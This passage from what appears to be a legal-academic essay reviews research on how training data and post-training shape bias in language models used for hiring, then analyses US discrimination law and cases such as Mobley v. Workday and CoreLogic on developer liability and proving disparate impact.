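Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model's training depends partly on a random seed, which sets its starting values, among other things. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their seeds, and their CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Two runs on the same data would then typically differ by about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). The increase of 3.70 points is about twice that, so it is probably real, but the reduction of 1.85 could easily be noise. Scores for individual kinds of bias varied much more, and those for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points between seeds.

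Retraining a whole model to test one suspicion is expensive. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a cheaper method:

1. Pick test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Find the training documents that might have caused it.
3. Edit those documents and repeat only that portion of the training, starting from a saved copy of the model.
4. Compare the new model with the original on the same questions.

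The researchers applied this to gender bias by swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions. They then tested whether the model could work out which person a pronoun referred to, which models do better when the pronoun fits the stereotype for a profession. They count the data as a cause if changing it measurably changes the model's behaviour, even if other causes remain. This definition is sensible for a scientist, though a court may want more. By this definition, neither the pronouns alone nor the documents found by standard methods fully explained the model's biases.

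A stereotype score doesn't measure who gets a job, which is the larger problem for a discrimination claim. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in practical tasks. A model could assign "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" and still recommend the right candidate.

### Before and after post-training

Hiring experiments directly measure a model's decisions about people. Some compare a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, with the finished assistant built from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. Each model had to choose one candidate from each of 70,800 fictional pairs. The résumés stated each candidate's gender,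 race and disability status outright.

The candidates in a pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to estimate separately how much each trait adds to the logarithm of the odds of selection. For the ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, the coefficient for being a woman rose by 0.1008, from 0.0255 to 0.1263. Since e^0.1263 is about 1.135, a woman's odds against an equally qualified man were 13.5% better than even after post-training. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives this table.

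| Candidate | Change in odds, before post-training | Change in odds, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black, compared with white | +1.9% | +10.1% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | -3.4% | -8.3% |

Post-training also changed how the models treated candidates with no work experience. By the study's estimates, a disabled candidate had about 16% lower odds than a non-disabled candidate when both lacked experience, but about 9% lower odds when both had some. Women and Black candidates still had an advantage when they lacked experience, but a smaller one.

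Wang and colleagues describe their main result as post-training amplifying the role of race, gender and disability. This is true in absolute terms, but post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by between 235% and 352%, while the disability penalty grew by 152%. Before post-training, the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and their choices were close to random.

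It may be fairer to express each effect in years of education. Before post-training, being disabled hurt a candidate's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, and afterwards as much as having 0.9 fewer years. The advantage for women rose from 1.2 to 1.3 years, and for Black candidates from 0.9 to 1.0. Relative to education, then, post-training made disability matter less and barely changed the importance of race and gender. This doesn't help a disabled applicant much, since the model passes her over more often than before. But it is hard to say what post-training should have left unchanged, because no employer could use a tool that ignores qualifications.

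#### What a matched pair can isolate

A matched pair of models shares its architecture and pretraining, so post-training is a good explanation for a difference between the two. In post-training, a developer typically trains the model on example conversations and on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and rewards it for correct solutions. The developer chooses the data for each step, the training methods and how long to train. Comparing the models before and after post-training measures the combined effect of all these choices. The developer might have produced the same disability penalty with different conversations, or removed it by changing the rewards.

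Pretraining could still be partly responsible. If a base model chooses almost at random, its choices cannot reveal which associations it has learned. Post-training might teach it to act on biased associations it had already learned from web text. This would explain an apparent conflict with Yahia and colleagues, who found that stereotype scores rise early in pretraining and barely change afterwards. For one of their models, nearly all the rise came in the first 7% of pretraining. The explanation seems plausible, but neither study tested it.

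Only one model family in the study, Olmo-3, has fully public training data. Wang and colleagues took its collection of 2.15 million example conversations, focused on the 110,295 that deal with safety, and used language models to classify what these said about each group. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety conversations, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among conversations that argued for a group's equal standing. Disability had 34% fewer of these than gender and 40% fewer than race.

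The theory that supportive text improves a group's chances is an interesting lead, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing three groups in the data of one model family, and many other things about disability could explain why models treat it differently. The theory also fits only part of the result. If it were right, having less supportive text should mean a smaller improvement, but disabled candidates did worse after post-training than before. The researchers also found that the internal effect of a disability label had shifted in an unfavourable direction by the model's final layer, but this doesn't show which conversations produced the change.

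#### The penalty for older applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models from different companies before and after post-training. Each model chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. Names signalled the applicants' race and gender, and graduation years signalled their age. Each model received every version of every comparison 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half of them.

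The base models called back older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened this gap by another 3.6 points, with increases in eight of the ten models. The changes for race and gender were smaller and much less consistent. Post-training improved the chances of Black applicants by 1.5 points on average, but almost all of this came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had penalised Black names by about 7 points. Without those two models, the change was close to zero.

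The developer of Olmo published copies of the model from several points in post-training, which allowed Bone and colleagues to measure the age penalty at different stages. They report in an appendix that the penalty was 5.1 points in the base model and 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. It was 9.4 and then 9.3 points after the later steps, which used preferences and rewards.

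This narrows the search considerably, because supervised fine-tuning is mostly learning from a curated collection of text. It doesn't identify which conversations mattered or rule out the training settings. It also concerns only one model, and Bone and colleagues say the question remains open for the others. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest improvement in matching applicants' skills to the job, so a developer couldn't simply skip it.

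It is unclear whether the penalty is for age itself. The profiles gave a job title, degree, school, graduation year and skills, but not the length of each job. If one senior engineer graduated in 1991 and another in 2015, a model may treat the first as someone whose career has stalled. That would still disadvantage older applicants, but the employer might try to defend it as a judgment about careers.

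Post-training also made the models' decisions more alike. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models called her back less than half the time. Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models' assessments of who was well qualified became more similar. Among the post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If developers use similar post-training data, an applicant rejected by one employer's tool may be rejected by other employers' tools too.

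### Audits of finished models

Most discrimination research on language models consists of audits, which imitate a long-standing method in labour economics. Economists send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and count the replies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this method to 14 models, using 6,006 real job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates, each pairing a distinctively white name with a distinctively Black one. They then asked each model to decide, "yes" or "no", whether to offer a phone interview, considering each candidate separately.

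GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and treated both the same in the other 94% of pairs. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

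Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. This explanation fits what Wang and colleagues found, but the audit did not test it. The audit included only one model from the older generation, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the reversal could partly reflect something peculiar to that model. Models of the same generation also varied widely. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none.

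*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a second large audit, reached a different result on gender. It used 2,484 anonymous résumés, with twelve versions of each covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read each version in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert, then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Racial differences were less consistent.

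The two audits of whether language models prefer men or women are easier to reconcile than they look, because they asked the models for different things and gave them different information.

Keita and colleagues changed the descriptive words as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" and "technical" in the male versions and "empathetic" and "understanding" in the female versions. When they gave both versions the same descriptive words, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between about a third and three fifths of the total gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. An audit that changes only names would miss the effect of the descriptive words, even though real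 applicants do describe themselves differently.

Results also depend on the kind of answer a model is asked to give. A model could be more likely to call a woman for interview and still expect her to earn less, so two tests could point in opposite directions without either being wrong. The format can also exaggerate or hide a preference. If a model rates one candidate slightly above another and has to choose between them, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues, the small difference may decide the outcome every time. If it answers yes or no to each candidate separately, both may pass, which hides the difference. Bone and colleagues checked for this by repeating their experiment with ratings from 1 to 10. Post-training still hurt older applicants, but by only 0.075 points.

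Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's decisions. Keita and colleagues' review describes a study in which acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the same prompt. In another study it covers, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once researchers added realistic details about the company and the job, and gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer's own prompt could therefore create or remove a disparity without any change to the training data.

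The choice of cue is especially important for race. A name or a statement such as "Race: Black" identifies the candidate's race directly, and post-training may have taught the model to be careful with such information. Dialect is a less direct cue. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, and in which instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it. Most of the filters described in the previous section were more likely to remove text in this dialect. That filtering may contribute to the bias, but the bias may instead come from what the training data contains about the dialect's speakers, rather than from a shortage of their writing.

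These audits also test for something closer to disparate treatment than disparate impact. They hold qualifications equal and change the signal of race or gender, so they detect whether a model responds to the protected characteristic itself. A disparate-impact claim usually starts from the selection rates of real applicants, who differ in many ways. A tool could ignore names and still reject Black applicants at a higher rate because it gives higher scores to applicants with degrees from certain universities or unbroken careers, and an audit with matched résumés would not detect that disparity.

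The results also go out of date quickly. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and employers may be using tools built on later models. Since the direction of racial bias has already changed once, an audit of earlier models is weak evidence about those tools.

### Data as a cause

A developer can no longer plausibly argue that the choice of training data cannot affect a model's decisions. Tice and colleagues changed only the training text, and their models' choices shifted by 36 percentage points. Trhlik and colleagues changed stereotypes by removing a small share of sentences, and their control experiment ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation.

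The applicant's claim against a quality filter is much weaker. The filter that Yahia and colleagues tested had inconsistent effects on stereotypes. In recent hiring experiments, a Black name or a stated race was more often an advantage than a disadvantage. The tool used on her may be an exception, or may respond to something other than race, but she couldn't rely on general research to show that the filter was to blame.

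Disabled and older applicants have better evidence, and it points to post-training data more than to web filters. Disability law clearly protects job applicants from such effects, but age law may not. Applicants may therefore find the age penalty hardest to challenge, even though it is the one that Bone and colleagues traced most closely to one step of training.

These applicants lack an ablation that tests how training data affects hiring decisions. Such experiments seem to be rare, and perhaps none has been published, but Olmo-3's open data makes one fairly easy to design. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the base model on the published conversations, and another on a version that contains as much text supporting disabled people as text supporting racial minorities. They would repeat both runs with several random seeds and give all the models the hiring test that Wang and colleagues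 used. If the disability penalty shrank by more than differences between seeds could explain, the make-up of the data would be one of its causes.

Outside researchers could run this experiment. Tice and colleagues have already post-trained their own models on the same collection, and supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what pretraining used. Testing a web filter in the same way means repeating the pretraining, which took them about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each model. For a commercial model with secret data, only the developer could run either experiment.

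## Which developers and which outputs the law reaches

If researchers ran an experiment that let them trace a hiring disparity to a developer's choice of training data, a rejected applicant could use the result against the developer only if discrimination law covers that developer. Congress wrote the main statutes with employers, landlords and lenders in mind, and each statute has its own rule about who can be sued.

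### Who can be a defendant

Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act apply to employers and employment agencies. An employer is a business with at least 15 employees (20 under the age statute) in 20 or more weeks of the year, and the definition includes "any agent" of that business. An employment agency regularly finds workers for employers or, under Title VII and the disability statute, jobs for workers. A developer that sells software to an employer doesn't employ the applicants, so applicants who sue it have to show that it is the employer's agent or an employment agency.

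For the most part, the Fair Housing Act forbids acts without specifying who might commit them. Its central provision makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or another protected characteristic. A landlord is the obvious defendant, but a town council that blocks a housing development can also make homes unavailable. An AI developer therefore doesn't have to be a landlord or seller to be covered, but the applicant has to show that the developer made the home unavailable.

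Credit law is narrower because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors, meaning those who regularly extend, renew or continue credit, or regularly arrange for it. The term also covers a company that takes over a loan from the original lender and participates in the credit decision. A bank that scores borrowers with a language model is a creditor, but the model's developer normally isn't, unless it also does something like matching borrowers with lenders. Since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B, a borrower who sued a developer over a disparate impact would have to persuade the court both that the Act covers the developer and that it allows disparate-impact claims.

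### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on AI vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal trial court for northern California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers. His complaint alleges, among other things, that Workday's tools rely on biased training data.

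#### The 2024 ruling on agents

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a revised complaint go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. Such an agency finds candidates for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself. He encountered Workday's software only when he applied. Lin accepted the theory that Workday is an agent.

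Lin began with the text of the law, reasoning that if "employer" includes an employer's agents, then agents must obey the same prohibitions. Appeals courts elsewhere had applied this to outside companies that took over traditional employer functions, such as hiring. In *Spirt* (1982), a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The appeals court found the company liable as an agent because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits to it. The court did not consider how the company did the calculations. Lin concluded that the law should treat a company that screens applicants with AI the same as one that pays people to read résumés.

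Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin thought that Workday had raised the argument too late and that the reasons for protecting supervisors didn't apply anyway. Workday isn't an individual employee with limited resources, and Mobley did not allege that Workday's customers tightly control its tools.

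She also worried about a gap in the law. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but its customers don't. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors couldn't be agents, then perhaps nobody would be liable. The gap is smaller in a disparate-impact case, because an employer can be liable for a tool's effects without knowing about them.

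Not every software supplier is an agent, though. Lin imagined an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty. The company that made the spreadsheet program isn't the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The email provider that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either. But Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, and do more than apply an employer's criteria by rote.

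This contrast helps claims about training data, because an employer who asks a model for the strongest candidates, unlike one who filters by birth date, relies on criteria the model learned from data that the developer chose. But Lin did not hold that choosing training data is itself a function that employers delegate. She accepted the use of the tools to screen applicants as the practice for Mobley's claim. The alleged bias in the data was only one reason to infer that the tools discriminate.

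#### Later rulings

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim, in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday argued that nobody could join, because it does not recommend or screen out applicants. But one of its features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that a tool can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, so a "low" score might be enough. To belong to the group, an applicant has to meet three conditions:

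1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday's system rejected the application automatically.

Lin also repeated the spreadsheet limit. The group excludes applicants screened only on criteria that the employer selected, even if Workday's software did the screening.

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, disagreeing with the appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the statute to applicants, and that the Supreme Court had since told courts to stop deferring to federal agencies. Lin answered that the 2017 decision Mobley relied on had not depended on deference, and that courts may still find an agency's view persuasive.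 Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the ruling changed little because applicants have brought such claims for years. Older applicants who sue elsewhere would still need other courts to agree with her ruling.

The June 2026 ruling concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed because the California Supreme Court had held in *Raines* (2023) that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She also allowed applicants from outside California to use the state's law. Workday had not challenged their allegations that it trains and operates its tools in California, HR Dive reports. The place of training therefore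 helped to decide which state's law applies, though Lin didn't rule that the training was unlawful.

Workday then asked for permission to appeal the March ruling immediately. Lin refused in July because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit therefore hasn't considered her view of age claims.

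The applicants have since asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

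Nobody has yet proved that Workday acted as an agent or that its tools discriminate. Lin is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow her rulings. Even if her reading of the law is correct, the agency theory could fail if recruiters ignored the scores.

### Tenant-screening companies

Courts have considered similar questions in housing. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher, sued SafeRent after the low score it gave her led a Massachusetts apartment building to reject her. She and others alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and did not account for vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent, and that it disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. In July 2023, a federal trial court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims. The parties then settled, so the court never decided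 whether SafeRent had violated the Act. Under the settlement, which the court approved in November 2024, SafeRent paid about $2.3 million and agreed to limit its scoring of voucher holders, without admitting fault.

A company's lawyers are more likely to cite *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, a 2023 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. CoreLogic sold landlords a platform called CrimSAFE, which checked applicants for criminal records. According to the court, Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son Mikhail to move in with her, but the landlord refused after CrimSAFE found a record. The leasing staff didn't explain why and told her to get the report from the screening company, which she tried and failed to do. The landlord accepted him after she and the Center filed a complaint with a state commission.

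After a trial, the district court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims, reasoning that the Fair Housing Act does not cover a company that makes no rental decisions. The federal government disagreed, telling the appeals court in November 2023 that a screening company can be liable, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*.

The Second Circuit decided the appeal, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), on 20 February 2026. MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026) reports that the court rejected the idea that the Act excludes certain types of defendant, but agreed that CoreLogic had not caused the denial of housing. The court also held that the Center had no standing to sue. A developer can therefore be a defendant in a housing case and still win because someone else made the decision.

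How much this protects AI developers depends on why CoreLogic was not the cause. The landlord had chosen the criteria that picked out the record, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026). If that was decisive, CrimSAFE resembles Lin's spreadsheet, while SafeRent is more like Workday because it devised its own formula for scoring tenants. The cases would then be fairly consistent. But Law360 summarises the ruling more broadly, saying the company was protected because it did not make the housing decision. If that is the rule, a developer could design every part of a score and escape liability as long as a landlord had the final say.

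The narrower reading seems better for AI scores. A landlord who sets a rule about criminal records knows what the software will look for, while one who receives a score of 443 out of 850 can accept or reject it but can't easily tell what produced it. But courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont have to follow the Second Circuit, and a developer there would argue for the broader reading.

### Three developers

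Two questions recur in these cases: whether the deployer has handed over part of the decision, and whether the developer's own judgment shapes the result or the software only applies the deployer's criteria. The answers differ considerably across three common ways of selling or releasing a model.

#### A résumé screener

For a company that sells employers a tool for ranking applicants, the best argument for liability is close to Mobley's. Employers buy the tool so that they don't have to read every résumé, and a person may never read the résumé of an applicant ranked 900th. The seller decided what a good match looks like and marketed the tool for this purpose.

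The seller's best reply is Workday's argument that customers switch the ranking on, describe the job and make the final choice, so under the broader reading of *CoreLogic* the seller has caused nothing. This argument is most convincing when recruiters look at low-ranked applicants, or when the tool only checks requirements that the employer wrote. If the tool supplies its own ranking and recruiters mostly follow it, liability seems likely under Lin's approach.

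However, the seller might not have chosen the training data, since many such products use a language model that another company trained. The seller could still be answerable for the tool's effects, much as an employer is answerable for an aptitude test it bought. But if the problem comes from how web pages were filtered for the training data, the seller may be hardly more able to fix it than the employer using the tool.

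#### A general model behind an interface

An employer's program might send 200 résumés to a general-purpose language model through its developer's interface and ask for the ten best candidates. No court appears to have ruled on whether the developer of such a model is liable for a disparate impact in decisions like these. Workday, SafeRent and CoreLogic, by contrast, all sold products made for screening people.

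To establish liability, an applicant can argue that the employer has delegated the first round of selection to the developer, whatever the product's label. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change it at any time. The employer gave the model no criteria beyond "best", so its other criteria came from training. In the experiments by Bone and colleagues, for instance, post-training made models less likely to call back older applicants. The developer's choices could therefore put older applicants at a disadvantage even if the employer never mentions age.

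The developer can answer that it never agreed to screen anyone. In general agency law, an agent consents to act on someone's behalf and subject to that person's control. A developer agrees to return text in response to almost any prompt, and may not know that a customer is hiring. Its terms of use may forbid customers to make hiring decisions without human review. The employer also wrote the prompt, and the prompt alone can create or remove a disparity.

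The wording of the prompt could matter a good deal here. The model works much like a spreadsheet if an employer asks whether each résumé lists a nursing licence, but not if the employer asks who would make the best nurse. In both cases, the lack of any agreement to screen applicants is a serious obstacle to a claim. A claim looks plausible mainly when the developer advertises the model for recruitment or helps the employer set it up for that purpose.

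The claim is harder still if the company that sold the employer its tool built it on another company's model. The model's developer would then have to be an agent of the employer's agent. Agency law recognises subagents, but the applicant would need to show that the employer had authorised the seller to appoint one, and that the developer had agreed to take on part of the screening.

#### Published weights

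The third developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. An employer downloads it, trains it further on its own past hiring decisions, and uses it to rank applicants.

An applicant could argue that further training leaves much of the original model in place. Tice and colleagues found that differences caused by pretraining data persisted after every model went through the same post-training. The employer didn't choose the web pages and may have no way to learn which ones the developer removed. The original developer may therefore be the only company responsible for a disparity that begins in the pretraining data.

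But an agency claim against this developer would probably fail. The developer performs no task for the employer, has no control over what the employer does, and may not know that the employer exists. Publishing weights looks more like publishing a textbook on interviewing than conducting the interviews. Further training can also change a model's behaviour or erase what it learned earlier, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh found with compassion towards animals. The employer chose the last dataset, the task and the cut-off, so it is by far the more natural defendant.

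Some state laws also make it unlawful to aid another party's discrimination, even if the helper isn't that party's agent. Mobley made this claim under California law, and Lin dismissed it in July 2024 with permission to amend. Mobley would have needed to show that an employer discriminated, that Workday knew it, and that Workday gave substantial help. A developer that has never heard of the employer can't know that it discriminated. Some newer state and European laws avoid this problem by placing duties directly on developers.

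In all three cases the applicant can still sue the employer, which can't escape liability by delegating its hiring. But she may want more than compensation. A court could order an employer to stop using a tool, but not to retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

### Decisions and mere expression

Even a developer that the law covers isn't liable for everything its model writes. Title VII forbids an employer to classify applicants in a way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of employment opportunities because of a protected characteristic. A rejection clearly deprives an applicant of an opportunity, and a low score may too, even if the applicant would not have got the job anyway. In the May 2025 order, Lin explained that someone seeking a court order to stop a discriminatory practice need only show that they lost the chance to compete on equal terms. A claim for damages may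 require more.

If a chatbot tells a story in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man, it reproduces a stereotype, but nobody loses a job, a home or a loan. A chatbot's political opinion usually involves no decision that discrimination law covers, and political belief isn't a protected characteristic under the main federal statutes. Some local laws, such as the District of Columbia's, do protect political affiliation in employment, but an employer would still have to act on it. A person may reasonably object to either output, or to a model's poor score on a stereotype test, without having a disparate-impact claim.

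Many outputs fall between decisions and mere expression. Suppose a model summarises résumés for a recruiter and leaves out supervisory experience more often for women. Each summary is only text, but it could determine who gets an interview. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, argue that common fairness tests fit the law poorly because they often score the text without measuring its effect on the decision. In their résumé-summary example, a model can seem fair on a standard measure of summary quality and still lead to unequal interview rates. An applicant's lawyer would therefore want to test the model and the recruiter's decision together.

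Whether the law covers a model's advice can also depend on where the model is used. Suppose a model suggests less prestigious jobs to people who write in African American English. When they ask a general chatbot for career ideas at home, it is hard to identify an employer or an employment agency. But if a recruitment agency uses the same model to decide which vacancies to send people, a poor suggestion could amount to a failure to refer them for work. Workday also argued that Title VII and the disability statute do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, a question that Lin did not need to decide.

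Sometimes the wording of an output can itself break the law. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to make, print or publish a housing advertisement that indicates a preference based on race, religion or certain other characteristics, and Title VII has a similar rule for job notices. If a landlord asks a model for a friendly advertisement and publishes its line "perfect for a Christian couple", an applicant doesn't have to wait for a rejection to bring a claim. The landlord is the obvious defendant, having published the advertisement. It is an open question whether the developer also "made" it, but the claim would concern what the advertisement says, not a disparity in who got the home.

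## Proving that a data choice caused a disparity

A housing advertisement can break the law by its wording alone, but a disparate-impact claim starts with numbers. Before anyone has to justify a practice, the applicant must prove three things, which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed in her May 2025 order in *Mobley*:

1. There is a significant disparity that harms a protected group.
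2. The applicant has identified the specific practice or selection criterion she is challenging.
3. That practice causes the disparity.

It is fairly easy to prove that a minimum height for police officers caused a disparity, because everyone can see the rule and measure the candidates. This is harder to prove for a rule that deletes web pages from training data, because the rule is several steps away from any decision about a person.

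### What counts as the practice

Mobley's first complaint failed partly because it did not clearly identify the practice it challenged. In January 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley's revised complaint challenged the use of Workday's algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday objected that the tools differ between employers because they adapt to each customer's preferences, but Lin accepted the revised complaint in July 2024. Lin reasoned that Mobley's rejections from over 100 jobs in many industries made it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component.

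An applicant who blames training data could define the practice as the filter, the whole data mixture or the finished tool.

The filter is the most specific choice a plaintiff can name, and the court would know exactly what to change. Unlike the diploma rule in *Griggs*, however, the filter sorts web pages rather than people. Title VII also requires that the respondent "uses" the employment practice, and an employer that buys a screening tool doesn't use the filter. The developer did use it, but possibly years before the job existed. This objection seems hard to overcome for a general-purpose model. It is weaker for a model trained specifically for hiring, because choosing the data is then part of designing a selection test.

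Blaming the whole data mixture (all the sources, filters and weights) makes more scientific sense than blaming one filter, because a filter's effect depends on the rest of the data. Yahia and colleagues found that the same filter raised stereotype scores on one web corpus and lowered them on another. But a mixture still doesn't select anyone for a job, and it contains so many choices that blaming it is not much more specific than blaming the model's training.

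The finished tool is the easiest practice to prove, and it is the one Lin accepted. The applicant can compare the tool's recommendations for different groups without knowing anything about its training. The drawback is that the court can then decide the case without ruling on whether the developer should have used the filter, though the filter may still help to explain the disparity or suggest a remedy.

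#### When the elements cannot be separated

Under an exception in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the applicant can challenge a whole decision-making process if she proves that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". In an official memorandum, the Act's sponsors gave the example of a prison service's height and weight requirements, which were both meant to measure strength. A court could analyse the two requirements together because they were parts of one test.

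An applicant could describe a model's training data in the same way, since thousands of choices about data combine to produce a single score. The developer could reply that researchers routinely separate these elements, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. That reply is risky, because the applicant could then ask why the developer hasn't run such an experiment itself. The applicant's best answer is that "capable" should mean capable with the records and money a litigant could realistically obtain. No court appears to have decided this question for a model's training.

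An applicant who challenges a single finished tool may not need the exception, but it could matter more when a vendor sells several tools together. Workday's product has three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight both measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says in its November 2026 filings that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data.

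So far, Judge Lin has treated Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy". In 2025 she included applicants assessed by the HiredScore features in the group and postponed ruling on Workday's argument about different algorithms, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If she eventually accepts that argument, the applicants may have to prove a disparity for each feature. A claim about training data would be especially vulnerable because, by Workday's account, no single data choice affected everyone in the group.

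#### Judging one stage of a process

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether an employer can defend a discriminatory stage of a promotion process by pointing to a fair final result. Black employees of a state agency had been provisionally promoted to supervisor and had to pass a written examination to keep the position. According to FindLaw, 48 Black and 259 white candidates took the examination, and 54% of the Black candidates passed. That was about 68% of the white pass rate, which was therefore about 79%. The state then chose among those who had passed, and promoted about 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the examination and 14% of the white ones.

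The Court held 5 to 4 that these final figures were no defence. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and the employees who failed the examination had lost that opportunity. Similarly, an employer whose screening tool rejects too many Black applicants can't defend the tool by hiring a large share of the Black applicants who pass it.

*Teal* is less helpful to someone challenging a web filter, because no applicant has to pass the filter. Suppose that filtering makes a model harsher towards Black applicants, and post-training then makes it more generous by the same amount. The final scores show no disparity, and nobody lost an opportunity between the two training stages. The data choice can support a claim only if it affects how the tool treats applicants.

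### Measuring the disparity

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and they generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Courts don't have to follow the rule, and they often rely on statistical significance.

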